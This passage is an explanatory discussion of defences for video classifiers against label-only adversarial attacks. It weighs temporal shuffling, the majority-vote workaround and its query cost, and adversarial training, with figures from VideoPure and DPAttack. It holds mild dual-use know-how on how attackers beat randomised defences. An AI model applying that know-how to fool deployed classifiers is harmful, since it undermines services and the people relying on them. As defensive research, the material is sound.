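A randomised defence such as temporal shuffling can disrupt an attacker's binary search for the decision boundary. If a clip gets its usual label only 80% of the time, a search of 15 steps has a 3.5% chance of getting the usual label at every step. Taking a majority vote over five submissions per clip raises that chance to 41%, but it also raises the number of queries from 15 to 75. These figures overstate the attacker's difficulty, because labels are more stable far from the boundary and an error late in the search changes the result only slightly.

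Randomness raises the number of queries an attack needs, but it doesn't put a hard limit on how many the attacker can send. It also affects honest customers, since a borderline clip may get one label today and another tomorrow. The fooling rate becomes harder to measure as well. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have found a clip that fools the model only one time in five, so researchers should classify each finished clip several times before counting it as a success.

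Adversarial training changes the model instead of the clip. The developer creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. This adds no computation when the model classifies a clip, but training takes much more, about 11 times as much per training step if the developer uses ten gradient steps to create each example. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues write that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean clips and protects poorly against kinds of attack not used in training. They give no results for adversarial training on video.

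The image results suggest that adversarial training can help against label-only attacks. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded about half as often against an adversarially trained ImageNet model as against a standard ResNet-50. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and those attacks made faint changes, which adversarial training usually covers. To protect a video model against STDE, a developer would probably also have to train it on patched clips, then check that it still labels ordinary picture-in-picture videos correctly.
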